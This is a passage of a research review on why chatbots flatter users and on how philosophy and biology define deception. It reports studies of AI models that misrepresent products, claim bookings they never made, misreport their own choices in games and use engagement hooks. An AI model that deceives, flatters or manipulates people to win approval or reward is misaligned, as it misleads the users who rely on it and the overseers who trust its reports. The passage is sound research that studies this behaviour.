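El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when a model learns directly from success with an audience. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches for electronics, statements for election candidates and social media posts about news stories. The model wrote two versions of each message. GPT-4o mini then played twenty readers with different profiles, who commented on both versions and picked one. Training made the model more likely to produce the version most readers picked. In a second variant, whose results appear below, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments. El and Zou told the models to stay truthful, then used GPT-4o to check the messages for misrepresented products and false claims.

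| Task | Model | Contests won against its untrained self | Misleading messages before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Both models also became more likely to use populist rhetoric in the election task and to encourage unsafe behaviour in the social media task. El and Zou call this trade of honesty for competitive success "Moloch's Bargain".

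The bargain did not always hold. After training, Qwen misrepresented products more often but sold hardly any more of them, while Llama won more readers on social media and spread less disinformation. Some of the increases in misleading content were also small in absolute terms. Qwen made fewer than four extra misleading pitches per thousand in the sales task, although its disinformation on social media almost tripled.

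The simulated readers' choices seem to resemble those of real people. In 925 comparisons, human participants picked the trained Llama's product descriptions 56.2% of the time, very close to its win rate with the simulated readers.

This experiment supports the combined view because pressure to win produced falsehoods that El and Zou had told the models to avoid. But it can't separate the company's interest from the user's approval, because pleasing the reader and making the sale were the same event. It also left out what happens after a sale, such as refunds and repeat business. One trained model described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. A real shop might have had to refund customers for that.

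### Five tests and their predictions

The explanations make different predictions when someone changes one link in the chain and holds the others still.

| Test | If the company's interest drives flattery | If a trained disposition does | If the user's momentary wish does | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the model, change how it earns money | Replies change once the company adjusts the app around the model | Little change | Little change | The same models in apps and through developer access |
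| Keep the company, remove user ratings from training | Flattery continues by another route, such as choosing versions by return rate | Flattery falls if ratings caused it | Flattery falls, but users ask for it or go elsewhere | Open models measured after each stage of training |
| Examine open models whose makers track no retention | Little flattery and few hooks | As much as in commercial models with similar training | As much, if people's choices shaped the training data | Benchmarks that compare developers |
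| Compare immediate with delayed ratings | The company uses whichever rating better predicts revenue | Training on delayed ratings produces a different habit | Flattering answers score well at first and worse later | A month-long trial that tracked enjoyment |
| Tell users about the hook and let them switch it off | The company has a reason to hide the switch | The hook continues until someone switches it off | Users keep it, if the wish survives knowing about it | Forum users who had noticed the flattery |

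A test that removes one cause can mislead if another cause produces the same behavior. For example, if a company stopped training on ratings but still chose versions by how often users came back, its chatbot might flatter users just as much, and an observer could wrongly conclude that ratings had never mattered.

### The same model in two products

If the model stays the same, a new way of charging can't alter its replies unless the company also changes something around the model, such as its standing instructions or which requests go to which model. AI companies already sell the same models both as consumer apps and as pay-per-use access for software developers.

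Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, compared the two. They used a benchmark from *ELEPHANT* (2025), which defines social sycophancy as excessive protection of the user's desired self-image. It covers emotional validation, softened criticism, acceptance of the user's version of events, and taking the side of whoever is asking. The prompts came from the Reddit forum that Cheng and colleagues used. Pooled over all four behaviours, the rates were:

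| Model | Developer access | Consumer app |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

Three of the four models flattered more in the consumer product, which depends on people coming back, than through developer access, as the commercial explanation predicts. DeepSeek flattered more through developer access, where it told both parties to the same quarrel that they were in the right in 82.3% of cases, compared with 43.0% in its app.

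Results from earlier models complicate the pattern further. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) found nearly twice as much harmful behaviour from GPT-4o through developer access as in ChatGPT. It tested long conversations rather than single questions, and its measure included reinforcing delusions and giving harmful advice as well as flattery.

Klem and Peters say they can't tell from their design which feature of the apps caused the differences. A company may instruct its app to be warm because warmth sells subscriptions, because users like it, or because a designer thought a chatbot should be kind. In a cleaner trial, a company would randomly assign users of one model to an advertising version or a flat-fee version, have separate teams adjust each version for a few months, and then compare the replies. No company appears to have published such a trial.

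### Sycophancy before preference training

The combined view starts with approval, but much of the flattery may already be there before approval enters training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, studied three small open models whose makers had released a copy after each stage of training. Pretraining on general text comes first. In supervised fine-tuning, the model then imitates example answers. Only after that does preference training teach it to favour the better of two answers. The models' average scores for social sycophancy were:

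| Model | After pretraining | After example answers | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Most of the increase came from training the models to imitate example answers. The paper also measured how often the models agreed with users' opinions and how often they abandoned a correct answer under pressure. Across the nine combinations of model and measure, preference training raised sycophancy in only four, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. OLMo 3's largest rise in agreement with opinions, 11.7 points, came in a final training stage that rewarded verifiable answers, so it is hard to attribute to people's taste for praise.

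This is a serious problem for the idea that the flattery begins with users' approval. It is less of a problem for the idea that the flattery is a trained disposition, which can come from imitation as easily as from reward. It also shifts responsibility toward developers, who choose the example answers.

But approval may have had an earlier influence, through those examples. Commercial models that had already been through preference training wrote a sizable share of them, and a small model that imitates that writing could inherit flattery that other people's ratings had produced. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace this influence. They also found that in the preference data for all three models, the preferred answers tended to be more sycophantic than the rejected ones, so the pressure that Shapira and colleagues describe was present even where it changed little.

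The study also did not cover live thumbs-up clicks like those OpenAI used for GPT-4o. Meta's trial of heart reactions came closer to the proposed test because it compared versions of one company's chatbot trained with and without predicted hearts. Training on predicted hearts changed the chatbot's behaviour considerably. Ratings may have little effect on a small research model but a large effect on a product with hundreds of millions of people clicking.

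### Open models and measures of retention

OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 also bear on the third test. Their maker, the Allen Institute for AI, is a nonprofit with no subscriptions to sell, yet both models are highly sycophantic. A model can therefore be sycophantic even if its own maker has no commercial motive, though borrowed example answers may carry over sycophancy from companies that had one.

Benchmarks that compare developers point to the same conclusion. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models with 660 prompts designed to elicit manipulative behaviour. On its measure of "user retention", Llama 3 70B, whose weights anyone can download, had the highest rate at 97%. Mistral 7B, another open-weight model, reached 93%, compared with 84% for GPT-4o and 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) tested two open-weight models, Gemma-3 and Phi-4,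 alongside OpenAI's o3-mini and Claude-4. All four encouraged companionship much more often than they set boundaries.

A company that releases open weights may still have an interest in retention. Meta made Llama and runs consumer chatbots, and Google made Gemma. The models in these comparisons also differ in many other ways, including their training data, size and developers.

The word "retention" in these benchmarks can also mislead. Kran and colleagues counted a reply if it tried to foster a sense of friendship, but they did not check whether users came back. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) likewise had three language models grade replies as low, medium or high on "Retention/Engagement". These grades describe the replies, and a friendly reply may not bring users back.

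Judges also disagree about what counts as a hook. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on 969 opening messages taken or adapted from real ChatGPT conversations. It defined an engagement hook as any tactic that prolongs a conversation, encourages return visits or fosters emotional dependence beyond what the user asked for. Claude Opus 4.6 found hooks in 49.3% of the relevant replies, while GPT-5.4 found them in 79.3% of the same replies. In a small check, slightly rewording the user's message changed the verdict on hooks in 14 of 36 comparisons.

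Part of the difficulty is that a follow-up question can be good care. The woman with the business plan needed someone to ask what delivery would cost per box, even though that question also invites another message. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) audited GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika in conversations with vulnerable people and criticised them for asking too few follow-up questions. In exploratory comparisons, GPT-4.1 probed less with users who reported more depression, anxiety and loneliness. If a company were using questions mainly to keep its most dependent users, one would expect more probing with these users.

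### Sycophancy after GPT-4o

OpenAI's later models are less sycophantic. Kirgis and colleagues had a language model play a user with conspiratorial, manic or pseudoscientific ideas and hold 20-turn conversations with ChatGPT. Research assistants graded every reply. In the ordinary chat interface, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-5, with severe cases weighted more heavily. GPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic act per turn.

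Other measures changed in the same direction. *PersistBench* (2026), which tests how models use long-term memories about a user, reported a sycophancy failure rate of 69.5% for GPT-4o and 36.0% for GPT-5.2. Huang and colleagues checked models against rules on nine behaviours, including flattery, hooks and claims to have feelings. GPT-4o broke the rules in about 40% of checks and GPT-6 Astra in 19.2%. The largest fall was at xAI, from 67.3% for Grok-3 to 13.8% for Grok-4.7 within 19 months.

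The industry as a whole has not followed. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found no significant trend in models' sycophancy by release date since 2024. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), Gemini's average score rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in 3.0. DeepSeek's and Alibaba's open-weight models stayed near 60% on Huang and colleagues' checks.

OpenAI was under heavy commercial pressure throughout this period, as its "Code Orange" shows, so such pressure doesn't always keep flattery high. But the company also faced lawsuits and public anger over GPT-4o, and reducing flattery may have been profitable. The commercial explanation can therefore account for a rise or a fall in flattery equally well, which makes it hard to refute. A useful test would require predicting beforehand which change would be profitable. OpenAI's complaint that GPT-5 wasn't connecting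 with users suggests that some people at the company expected warmth to be profitable, and that the company still kept a less flattering model as the default.

The fall also counts against any simple version of the user's explanation. People presumably liked praise about as much in 2026 as in 2025, but the new models gave them less of it. The training changed, so developers can clearly alter the disposition. We can't tell from the scores why OpenAI altered it.

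Even a before-and-after comparison of one product is unreliable. Kirgis and colleagues compared two tests of GPT-5, one from August 2025 and one from October, run under the same model name and through the same API. In August the model showed roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as protective behaviour, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help. In October the ratio was roughly reversed. Linking a change in flattery to a change in revenue requires knowing exactly when the company altered the model, and companies often don't announce it.

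### Later ratings and informed choices

The remaining tests concern the user's own wishes. Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial suggests that an immediate rating can be a poor predictor of a later one, but neither that trial nor Sharma and colleagues' study had people rate the same answer twice.

Researchers could test this directly by randomly assigning people to receive frank or flattering comments on a real decision, then asking them to rate the comments immediately and again once they knew how the decision had turned out. The woman with the snack boxes would rate her reply at midnight and again after her first month of delivery bills. Each person's second rating would depend partly on luck, but with enough participants, luck would affect both groups about equally. If people still rated the flattering replies higher, it would be hard to argue that those replies satisfied only a momentary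 wish.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) offers a possible starting point for the test of informed choice. It used chatbot conversations about planning a trip and preparing a presentation, with five manipulative suggestions hidden in each. Participants could accept or decline most of the suggestions and flag any message that seemed manipulative. Researchers could adapt this design by telling half the participants in advance that the chatbot's closing offers tend to prolong conversations, then giving everyone a switch to turn the offers off. If informed participants left the offers on about as often as uninformed ones, concealment was probably not the reason people kept them on.

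The switch would have to remove only the flattery, which is hard to do. *FIGS* (2026) instructed eight models to prioritise accuracy, and all eight became less sycophantic. But they also withheld praise or reassurance that the user deserved. The rate of such failures rose from 0.9% to 15.5% for GPT-6 Astra and from 5.5% to 41.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A user who turned such a setting off might therefore dislike the coldness rather than want flattery.

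Some people have already made a roughly informed choice about chatbot flattery. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and 140,416 comments from the ChatGPT forum on Reddit, from July to December 2025. They searched for 73 words related to sycophancy, read the discussions for themes, and estimated how common some themes were by counting words. About 8% of the discussion concerned custom instructions to reduce the flattery. Other users skipped over the compliments, switched to another chatbot or stopped confiding in AI altogether. But about 10% of the discussion expressed positive feelings about the behaviour, slightly more than the share expressing serious concern, and some users said that validation had helped them through trauma or isolation. People who know about the flattery evidently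 still disagree about whether they want it. These people chose to post about ChatGPT, though, so the proportions are weak evidence about users in general.

### What users believe about the cause

Participants in Noshin and colleagues' study gave much the same three explanations. Some blamed training, either because raters reward agreement or because the training text is full of people-pleasing. Many thought OpenAI had made ChatGPT agreeable on purpose to keep people engaged, and one compared this to the features of social networks. Others blamed users. One described the chatbot as a mirror of the person typing, and another thought users' desire for affirmation was shaping the replies other users received.

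This is good evidence of what these users believed but very weak evidence of what caused the flattery. They could see the replies, but not the training data, the A/B test results or the meetings where staff decided what to release. By July 2025, OpenAI had publicly blamed the flattery in its April update on training with user feedback, and newspapers had covered the story widely. Users who named human feedback as the cause may have been repeating that explanation, so a thousand posts that agree may not be independent observations.

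One user offered the text of GPT-4o's standing instructions, which told the model to "match the user's vibe". If the text is genuine, it shows that the company asked the model to imitate the user's tone to some degree. It doesn't show that the purpose was retention, since a designer who only wanted pleasant conversations could have written the same line.

Users had better evidence when they tested the chatbot's behaviour. One gave ChatGPT deliberately weak business ideas and reported that it supported them all. Others gave the same prompt to several chatbots, or asked the same question in neutral and leading forms. These experiments were small and uncontrolled, but praise for a plan designed to fail is some evidence of a disposition to flatter users, though not of where that disposition came from.

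## Who deceives whom under each answer

The reply about the snack boxes left a woman believing that a weak plan was sound. Many people would call that deception, but philosophers and biologists would require more. Some definitions require that somebody meant to mislead her, while others require only that misleading replies benefit whatever produces them. Whether anyone deceived her, and who, therefore depends on whose interest the reply served.

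### Intending a false belief

James Mahon's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. The dictionary definition is broader. It requires only causing someone to believe what is false, so a white object that looks red in a certain light deceives people. Under the traditional definition, the attempt has to succeed, but it needn't involve a lie. An academic who books a hotel room as "Dr.", hoping the staff will expect a wealthy physician, deceives them if they do, even though the title is true. Philosophers call a true statement used in this way a palter.

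Other philosophers have changed the definition to fit cases that it seems to get wrong:

| Proposed change | Case behind it | What it would cover here |
|---|---|---|
| The deceiver need not think the claim false, so long as he doesn't think it true | Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is, and it turns out to be dangerous | A company that never knew whether her plan was any good |
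| Keeping a false belief alive is enough | Someone would have given up a false belief but for what the deceiver did | Her existing belief that one in five visitors will subscribe |
| The deceiver must produce the evidence | Writing a book that claims to prove there are vampires in England, as opposed to recommending someone else's | A company that trains the chatbot itself |
| Keeping someone from a truth is enough | Hiding part of the newspaper so that someone won't learn of an earthquake | The missing delivery cost |
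| Letting a false belief stand is enough | Not correcting a child who believes in Santa Claus | Silence about the one in five |
| Intention is unnecessary | Steffi announces a talk on "Lewis", meaning David Lewis, and Paul expects C. S. Lewis | A model with no intentions, but also any honest misunderstanding |

Mahon doubts that hiding a truth is deception. Not knowing the capital of Estonia is different from believing it is Riga. The reply left out delivery, which kept the woman ignorant of a cost. It also called the plan well thought through, which gave her the false belief that an adviser had looked for problems and found none. The praise is therefore more likely to count as deception, although the omission may cost her more money.

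### Deception through an instrument

If the reply served the company's interest, the company may have deceived the user through the chatbot, as a grocer deceives customers through a rigged scale. The scale intends nothing, and the grocer doesn't need to watch each weighing. But a grocer might also have bought a faulty scale without noticing, or noticed the fault and kept quiet because it made him more money, so whether he deceived his customers depends on what he knew.

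Nobody at the company saw the woman's plan, so nobody there believed it was weak, but that isn't a complete defence. In an example that Mahon takes from the philosopher Annette Barnes, Alyce puts a fake rabbit in Evelyn's garden, where a shy real one lives. When Evelyn phones to say she is looking at a rabbit, Alyce can't know which one it is, but if it is the fake, Alyce has deceived her. A company that deliberately releases a chatbot that praises nearly every plan is in Alyce's position. Some of the plans are good, and the company can't tell which users the praise has misled.

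*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a test for "deliberately". An agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if another action would be just as good for the agent were it guaranteed to cause the same outcome. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the fire. If he were going to get the money anyway, he wouldn't light the match, so he intends to get the money. If the car were going to burn anyway, he would still light the match, so the car's destruction is a side effect. The full definition allows for several reasons at once by looking for the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would make an alternative at least as good.

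Suppose a franker version of ChatGPT had been certain to bring users back as often as HH, the flattering version that OpenAI released in April 2025. If OpenAI would have been equally happy with the franker version, then it intended the return visits, but not necessarily to mislead anybody. Ward and colleagues count necessary steps as intended, so a robot sent for coffee also intends to get the beans. Similarly, if OpenAI thought users' false beliefs brought them back, it intended those beliefs too. If it thought users were returning for better answers, it didn't intend the false beliefs, even if it was wrong about why users returned, because intention depends on what the agent believes.

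An awkward case in between is a company that knows its product will mislead some people and accepts this as a consequence of making it popular. Ward and colleagues would treat the false beliefs as a side effect, like Alice's car. Lawyers apply the term "indirect intent" to side effects that are almost certain, and it seems right here, since few people would excuse Bob for the car.

That is why the disputed internal warnings about HH matter. The facts are a little clearer for GG, the version OpenAI restored, because Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had already complained that recent updates were too sycophantic. If letting a false belief stand counts as deception, OpenAI may have deceived users who hadn't heard about the problem. But Altman's complaint was public, so it is hard to accuse the company of hiding the fault.

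A company can also get misleading replies without asking for them. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, told chatbots to serve both a user who wanted honest advice and an institution with its own interests. The chatbots used more empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unsupported claims and misleading truths than they did without the conflict. Unsupported claims rose by about 26% in both GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Telling a chatbot to look after the firm's interests can evidently have the same effect as telling it to mislead, and whoever wrote the instruction could honestly deny having asked for a false statement.

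### Deception without a deceiver

Female *Photuris* fireflies copy the flashes of another species to lure its males, then eat them. Biologists call this deception, though nobody supposes that a firefly intends to create a false belief, so their definition can't require intention. Anyone who thinks a chatbot's flattery is only a disposition acquired in training needs the same kind of definition to call it deceptive.

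Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, adapted one for AI from the biologists William Searcy and Stephen Nowicki. A signal is deceptive if:

- a receiver registers something, Y, from a signaller;
- the receiver responds in a way that benefits the signaller and would be appropriate if Y meant X; and
- X is not the case.

Functional deception means misleading a receiver in a way that benefits the sender, whatever the sender intends. Kenton and colleagues extended Searcy and Nowicki's definition to include withholding a signal. Searcy and Nowicki had left that out because most of the animals they study are rivals, whereas an assistant should be cooperating with its user. Under the extended definition, the silence about delivery counts along with the praise. The woman accepted the pitch, which would have been sensible if the praise had meant that the plan was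 sound, but the plan was not. The case therefore fits the definition if her acceptance benefited the sender, which is in doubt.

The philosopher Brian Skyrms defined deception mathematically in *Signals* (2010). A message is misleading if it lowers the probability of the true state of the world or raises the probability of a false one. A misleading message is deceptive if the sender sends it systematically and benefits at the receiver's expense. Suppose that half of all business plans are sound, and that a chatbot praises 95% of the sound ones and 80% of the weak ones. A user who knows these rates should raise her estimate that a plan is sound from 50% to 54% when the chatbot praises it. A user who thinks it praises only 10% of weak plans will raise her estimate to 90%.

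Skyrms measures the information a message carries about a state as:

information = log₂ (probability after the message ÷ probability before it)

When the plan is weak, the praise carries about −0.13 bits of information about its weakness for the informed user and −2.4 bits for the trusting user. The negative values mean that the praise moves both users away from the truth, but it moves the trusting user much further. Work in this tradition often assumes that the receiver responds as if she knew the sender's habits. This assumption fits a species that has lived alongside its predators for a million years better than it fits the trusting user.

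Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, accept the general idea but think Skyrms's formula catches too much. Under it, an animal that truthfully signalled "I am either terrestrial or amphibious" would count as deceptive if the vagueness suited it. The same problem arises in the Crawford–Sobel model of a biased adviser. With a bias of 0.05 and a plan worth 0.70, the honest message "good" leads the receiver to act at 0.733, which is closer to the sender's ideal of 0.75 than 0.70 would be, and slightly worse for the receiver. The message also raises the probability of many values that the plan doesn't have. By Skyrms's formula the sender has deceived the receiver, though the message was true and she knew exactly which plans it covered. Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation*, similarly objects that functional theories can label perfectly cooperative signalling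 deceptive.

Fallis and Lewis keep a simpler core definition, in which a sender deceives a receiver if the message misleads the receiver and the sender benefits from misleading her. Benefit replaces the intention required by the traditional definition, since it also explains why the misleading message wasn't an accident. If misleading the receiver benefits the sender, something such as natural selection will reinforce it.

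Artiga and Paternotte, in *Deception*, think a definition of deception shouldn't even require that the deceiver benefit. People tell white lies that help the listener, and some will do so even when it leaves them slightly worse off. On their account, something is deceptive if its function is to misinform someone or keep information from them, and it succeeds. Its function is whatever effect explains why it exists. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because of the pumping. For an artefact, the explanation can instead be what its designer intended.

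Praise may have survived training because it misled people or because it pleased them. "Great question" may please someone who doesn't believe it, in which case any false belief it causes is a side effect. But a favourable verdict on a business plan is worth much less to someone who knows that every plan gets one. Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred the endorsing chatbot and often called it objective, which suggests that they liked it partly because they believed it. Researchers could check by telling half of a group of raters that the praise is automatic. If those raters approved of it less, such praise was probably rewarded partly because it misled people.

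Artiga and Paternotte later argued in *Deception as Mimicry* (2023) that deception is a kind of mimicry. In their account, a deceptive trait partially copies something else, and its function is to produce the same state of mind that the original would, except that this state is false. A stick insect, for example, copies a branch. The reply about the snack boxes copies the wording of a reviewer who has checked the figures, and it affects her as a real review would.

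### What counts as a benefit to a model

A firefly that deceives its prey gets a meal, but a chatbot gets nothing from the woman's good opinion that evening. Kenton and colleagues suggest defining the chatbot's benefit as higher reward or lower loss, the score that training tries to reduce. One could also infer the model's goals from how it behaves in unfamiliar situations. Kenton and colleagues want the definition of deception to require a benefit because developers control what the model is rewarded for. A false statement that earns the model nothing is an error, and errors have too many causes for any single fix.

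When an animal gives a misleading call that endangers itself but saves its relatives, Fallis and Lewis count its genes as the beneficiary. By analogy, when a chatbot gains nothing from misleading a user, the beneficiary could be its disposition to flatter, which spread because earlier raters approved of misleading replies.

Read this way, the definition classifies some familiar cases well. Williams and colleagues' booking assistant, which learned to claim bookings it hadn't made, was clearly functionally deceptive. Meta's chatbot, which said goodbye early, was only making a mistake, because its users formed no useful false belief.

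Kenton and colleagues' definition also, strangely, makes deception depend on how the model was trained. Most of the increase in sycophancy that Yang and colleagues measured came from training on example answers, where a model lowers its loss by matching the example and no receiver has to believe anything. If the reply the woman received came from this imitation, it was an error, but the same words would be deceptive if they came from training on ratings. She would lose the same savings either way, so the definition is more useful to a developer looking for the cause than to her.

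In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) define benefit by the model's instructions, so a misleading message is deceptive if it would help the model do what its prompt asks. They had 18 models play simple games for points, in which a model chose A or B and then told the other player what it had chosen. All 18 misreported their choice in at least some conditions, and they generally did so more when lying could help them. In one comparison, lying could not help because the other player had already moved. Under this definition, flattery is deceptive if a chatbot's standing instructions tell it to bring users back and misleading them helps it do so. If the instructions ask only for honest help, a chatbot that gives the same flattery is failing to follow them.

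*AI Deception* (2024), by Peter Park and colleagues, defines deception more broadly, as systematically producing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. Taylor and Bergen drew on it for their own definition. Flattery learned from training on approval easily fits the broader definition, provided that "pursuit" covers a habit as well as a goal.

Ward and colleagues test a model's behaviour for intention to find out whether it has a goal. GPT-4 told a user with a suspected heart attack to call an ambulance and not to treat himself. When he said that an ambulance was on its way, it advised him to chew an aspirin. Its advice changed once help was guaranteed, so it had intended to get him help. The equivalent test here would be to tell the chatbot that the woman will give it a thumbs-up whatever it writes. If it then became frank, its aim had been to get her approval.

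Ward and colleagues point out that the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. The extra sentence probably drew attention to the explosive, but taken at face value, the refusal means that GPT-4 had translated the text to teach him. A promise of a thumbs-up could change a chatbot's tone for equally irrelevant reasons, so a researcher would need to try many wordings.

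### Self-deception and consent to flattery

If the reply served the woman's own wish, she may have deceived herself. *A Functional Analysis of Self-Deception* (Krstić, 2025) explains that this idea is awkward because people who intend to deceive themselves would know their own intention. Some philosophers avoid the paradox by saying that self-deceivers act on purpose but don't aim at the false belief. A chatbot makes this kind of self-deception easy. She could paste in the plan, avoid asking about its weaknesses because she would rather not hear them, and then treat the answer as an independent opinion.

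A user helps to deceive herself only if she has some suspicion that the chatbot will approve of whatever she brings it. Similarly, someone who takes every idea to a friend who loves every idea is helping to fool herself, unless she has no inkling that the friend is like that, in which case she has just been unlucky. Sharma and colleagues found that many Claude users looked for confirmation and few argued with the verdict, but the conversations don't show what those users suspected.

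Other users know the chatbot flatters them and like it. They have no false belief about the praise, so it is hard to see who has deceived them. Mahon discusses a servant who tells a caller that "Madam is not at home". The servant and the caller both understand this as a polite way of saying that Madam doesn't want visitors, so the servant arguably isn't trying to convey anything false. A chatbot's compliments could become a similar convention, and for some regular users they probably have.

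People consent only to what they understand. A user who turns on an encouraging mode has agreed to a warm tone and perhaps to some exaggeration, much as a patient in a drug trial agrees that her pill may be a placebo. The user hasn't agreed to let the chatbot leave out a cost that would ruin her business. The woman with the snack boxes hadn't agreed even to the exaggeration.

| Whose interest | Deceiver | Deceived | False belief | What is concealed |
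|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's | The company, through the chatbot, if it meant to mislead or knowingly let it happen | The user | That the praise is an honest verdict on her plan | How far the aim of bringing her back shaped the reply |
| A trained disposition | No one with intentions; the chatbot in the functional sense, if misleading people earned it reward | The user, and earlier the raters | The same | That weak plans get praise too |
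| The user's, and she half suspects it | The user | The user | That the plan has passed a test she avoided setting | Her own reason for not asking |
| The user's, and she knows it | No one | No one | None about the praise | Nothing about the praise, though she may still not know about delivery |

The raters belong in the second row because a model can mislead them first, as the booking assistant misled its simulated travellers. A company that trains on the misled raters' scores may itself be deceived before it becomes responsible for the model's disposition to mislead.

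### A model indifferent to truth

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished lying, in which the speaker keeps track of the truth in order to hide it, from bullshit, in which the speaker doesn't care whether what they say is true. Liang and colleagues count sycophancy as a form of bullshit. They also report a distinction from Hicks and colleagues (2024) between hard bullshit, which is meant to mislead the audience about the speaker's motives, and soft bullshit, which is indifferent to truth but has no hidden agenda. A company that tuned its chatbot to win customers while appearing only to give advice would be producing hard bullshit, whereas a sycophantic tendency left over from training fits the soft kind.

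Liang and colleagues measure indifference to the truth by comparing a model's statements with the probability it assigns to them when asked a multiple-choice question. Their Bullshit Index is 1 minus the absolute value of the correlation between the two. Suppose a model gives five plans a 90% chance of being sound and another five a 10% chance. If it calls only the first five sound, the correlation is 1 and the index is 0. If it also calls four of the second five sound, the correlation falls to a third and the index rises to 0.67. If it called only the second five sound, the index would again be 0, because a consistent liar's statements still depend on the truth.

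They then tested models trained for users' immediate satisfaction. In one set of scenarios, a shopping assistant based on Llama-3-8b had private information about the cheapest product. The table shows how often it claimed that the product had the feature the customer wanted:

| What the assistant's information said | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
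| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The index rose by 0.285. The model's estimates of what was true had stayed more accurate than its claims, so it had stopped reporting those estimates rather than become confused about the products. This fits Vennemeyer and colleagues' evidence that a model's agreement with a false claim need not come from ignorance.

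An assistant can deceive even if it is indifferent to whether its claims are true, just as Michael did with no view about the bridge. The traditional definition doesn't cover such cases, because it requires the deceiver to believe that the claim is false. The functional definitions fit better, because the misleading claims were rewarded. After training, more than 80% of the assistant's replies got the top satisfaction rating.

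*The Polite Liar* (2025) goes further and argues that training on human preferences makes models structurally indifferent to truth, because it rewards fluency, helpfulness and tone but not truth as such. This is overstated, since the reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested usually scored truthful answers higher, presumably because raters often notice and dislike mistakes. The argument is more convincing where raters can't check an answer, such as one about a stranger's business plan or a product whose details only the assistant can see.

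### True hooks and manipulation

A reply can mislead without containing anything false. The offer to draft an investor pitch was sincere, and the chatbot could have written a good one. But people don't usually write to investors about a plan that isn't ready, so the offer suggested that her plan was ready. It was a palter if somebody designed it to suggest that, and functionally deceptive if training reinforced it because users responded to the suggestion.

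True but misleading statements, or palters, may do more damage than unsupported ones. Liang and colleagues estimated how much each kind of misleading language worsened people's purchases in the shopping scenarios, holding the others fixed. Before training, a palter lowered the buyer's payoff by 0.49 on their scale, about the same as an unsupported claim. After training, a palter lowered it by 0.89, while the effect of unsupported claims barely changed. They used a language model to label the statements, and human judges agreed poorly with one another about which statements were misleading, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

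A chatbot can keep people talking without giving them a false belief. Jessie, the companion in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, did so by promising "one more thing", and people may have been right to believe there was one. This looks like manipulation, but philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. One account defines it as bypassing a person's rational deliberation, which would also cover a gruesome photograph on a cigarette packet. Another defines it as trickery that produces a faulty belief, desire or emotion, which leaves out peer pressure and emotional blackmail. A third defines it as pressure, which leaves out trickery.

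Kenton and colleagues combine the three. An AI's message is manipulative if the human responds in a way that benefits the AI, and does so because the message bypassed deliberation, induced a faulty state of mind, or threatened a penalty for not complying. The AI doesn't have to intend this. They concede that the definition covers jokes and plot twists, and they accept this because they would rather know about such influence than miss it. If keeping people in the conversation counts as a benefit to the AI, Jessie's line is manipulative, and so is a companion that makes its user feel guilty for leaving.

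Ward and colleagues describe a video recommender that scores a point whenever the user watches. It intends her to watch whether it shows her something she likes or something addictive, and since both earn the same point, its score gives it no reason to prefer the harmless option. She doesn't have to believe anything false about the videos. A chatbot scored on return visits would face the same choice between useful answers and hooks, so a complaint only about deception would leave out part of what users object to.

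### Whether disclosure would end the wrong

Deception doesn't require a stake hidden from the user, though the suspicion behind this question is that the sender has one. A white lie may have no selfish motive, and a poker player can deceive opponents who know she wants their money.

A conflict of interest is not sufficient for deception. A financial adviser on a secret commission may give advice that is true, complete and the same as a disinterested adviser would give. He hasn't deceived the client about the investment, but he may still have deceived her about himself. If she believes he has no stake, and he has encouraged that belief, he has deceived her. If she has never thought about it, she is only ignorant of his stake. Most chatbot users know that the company has a stake but not how much it matters.

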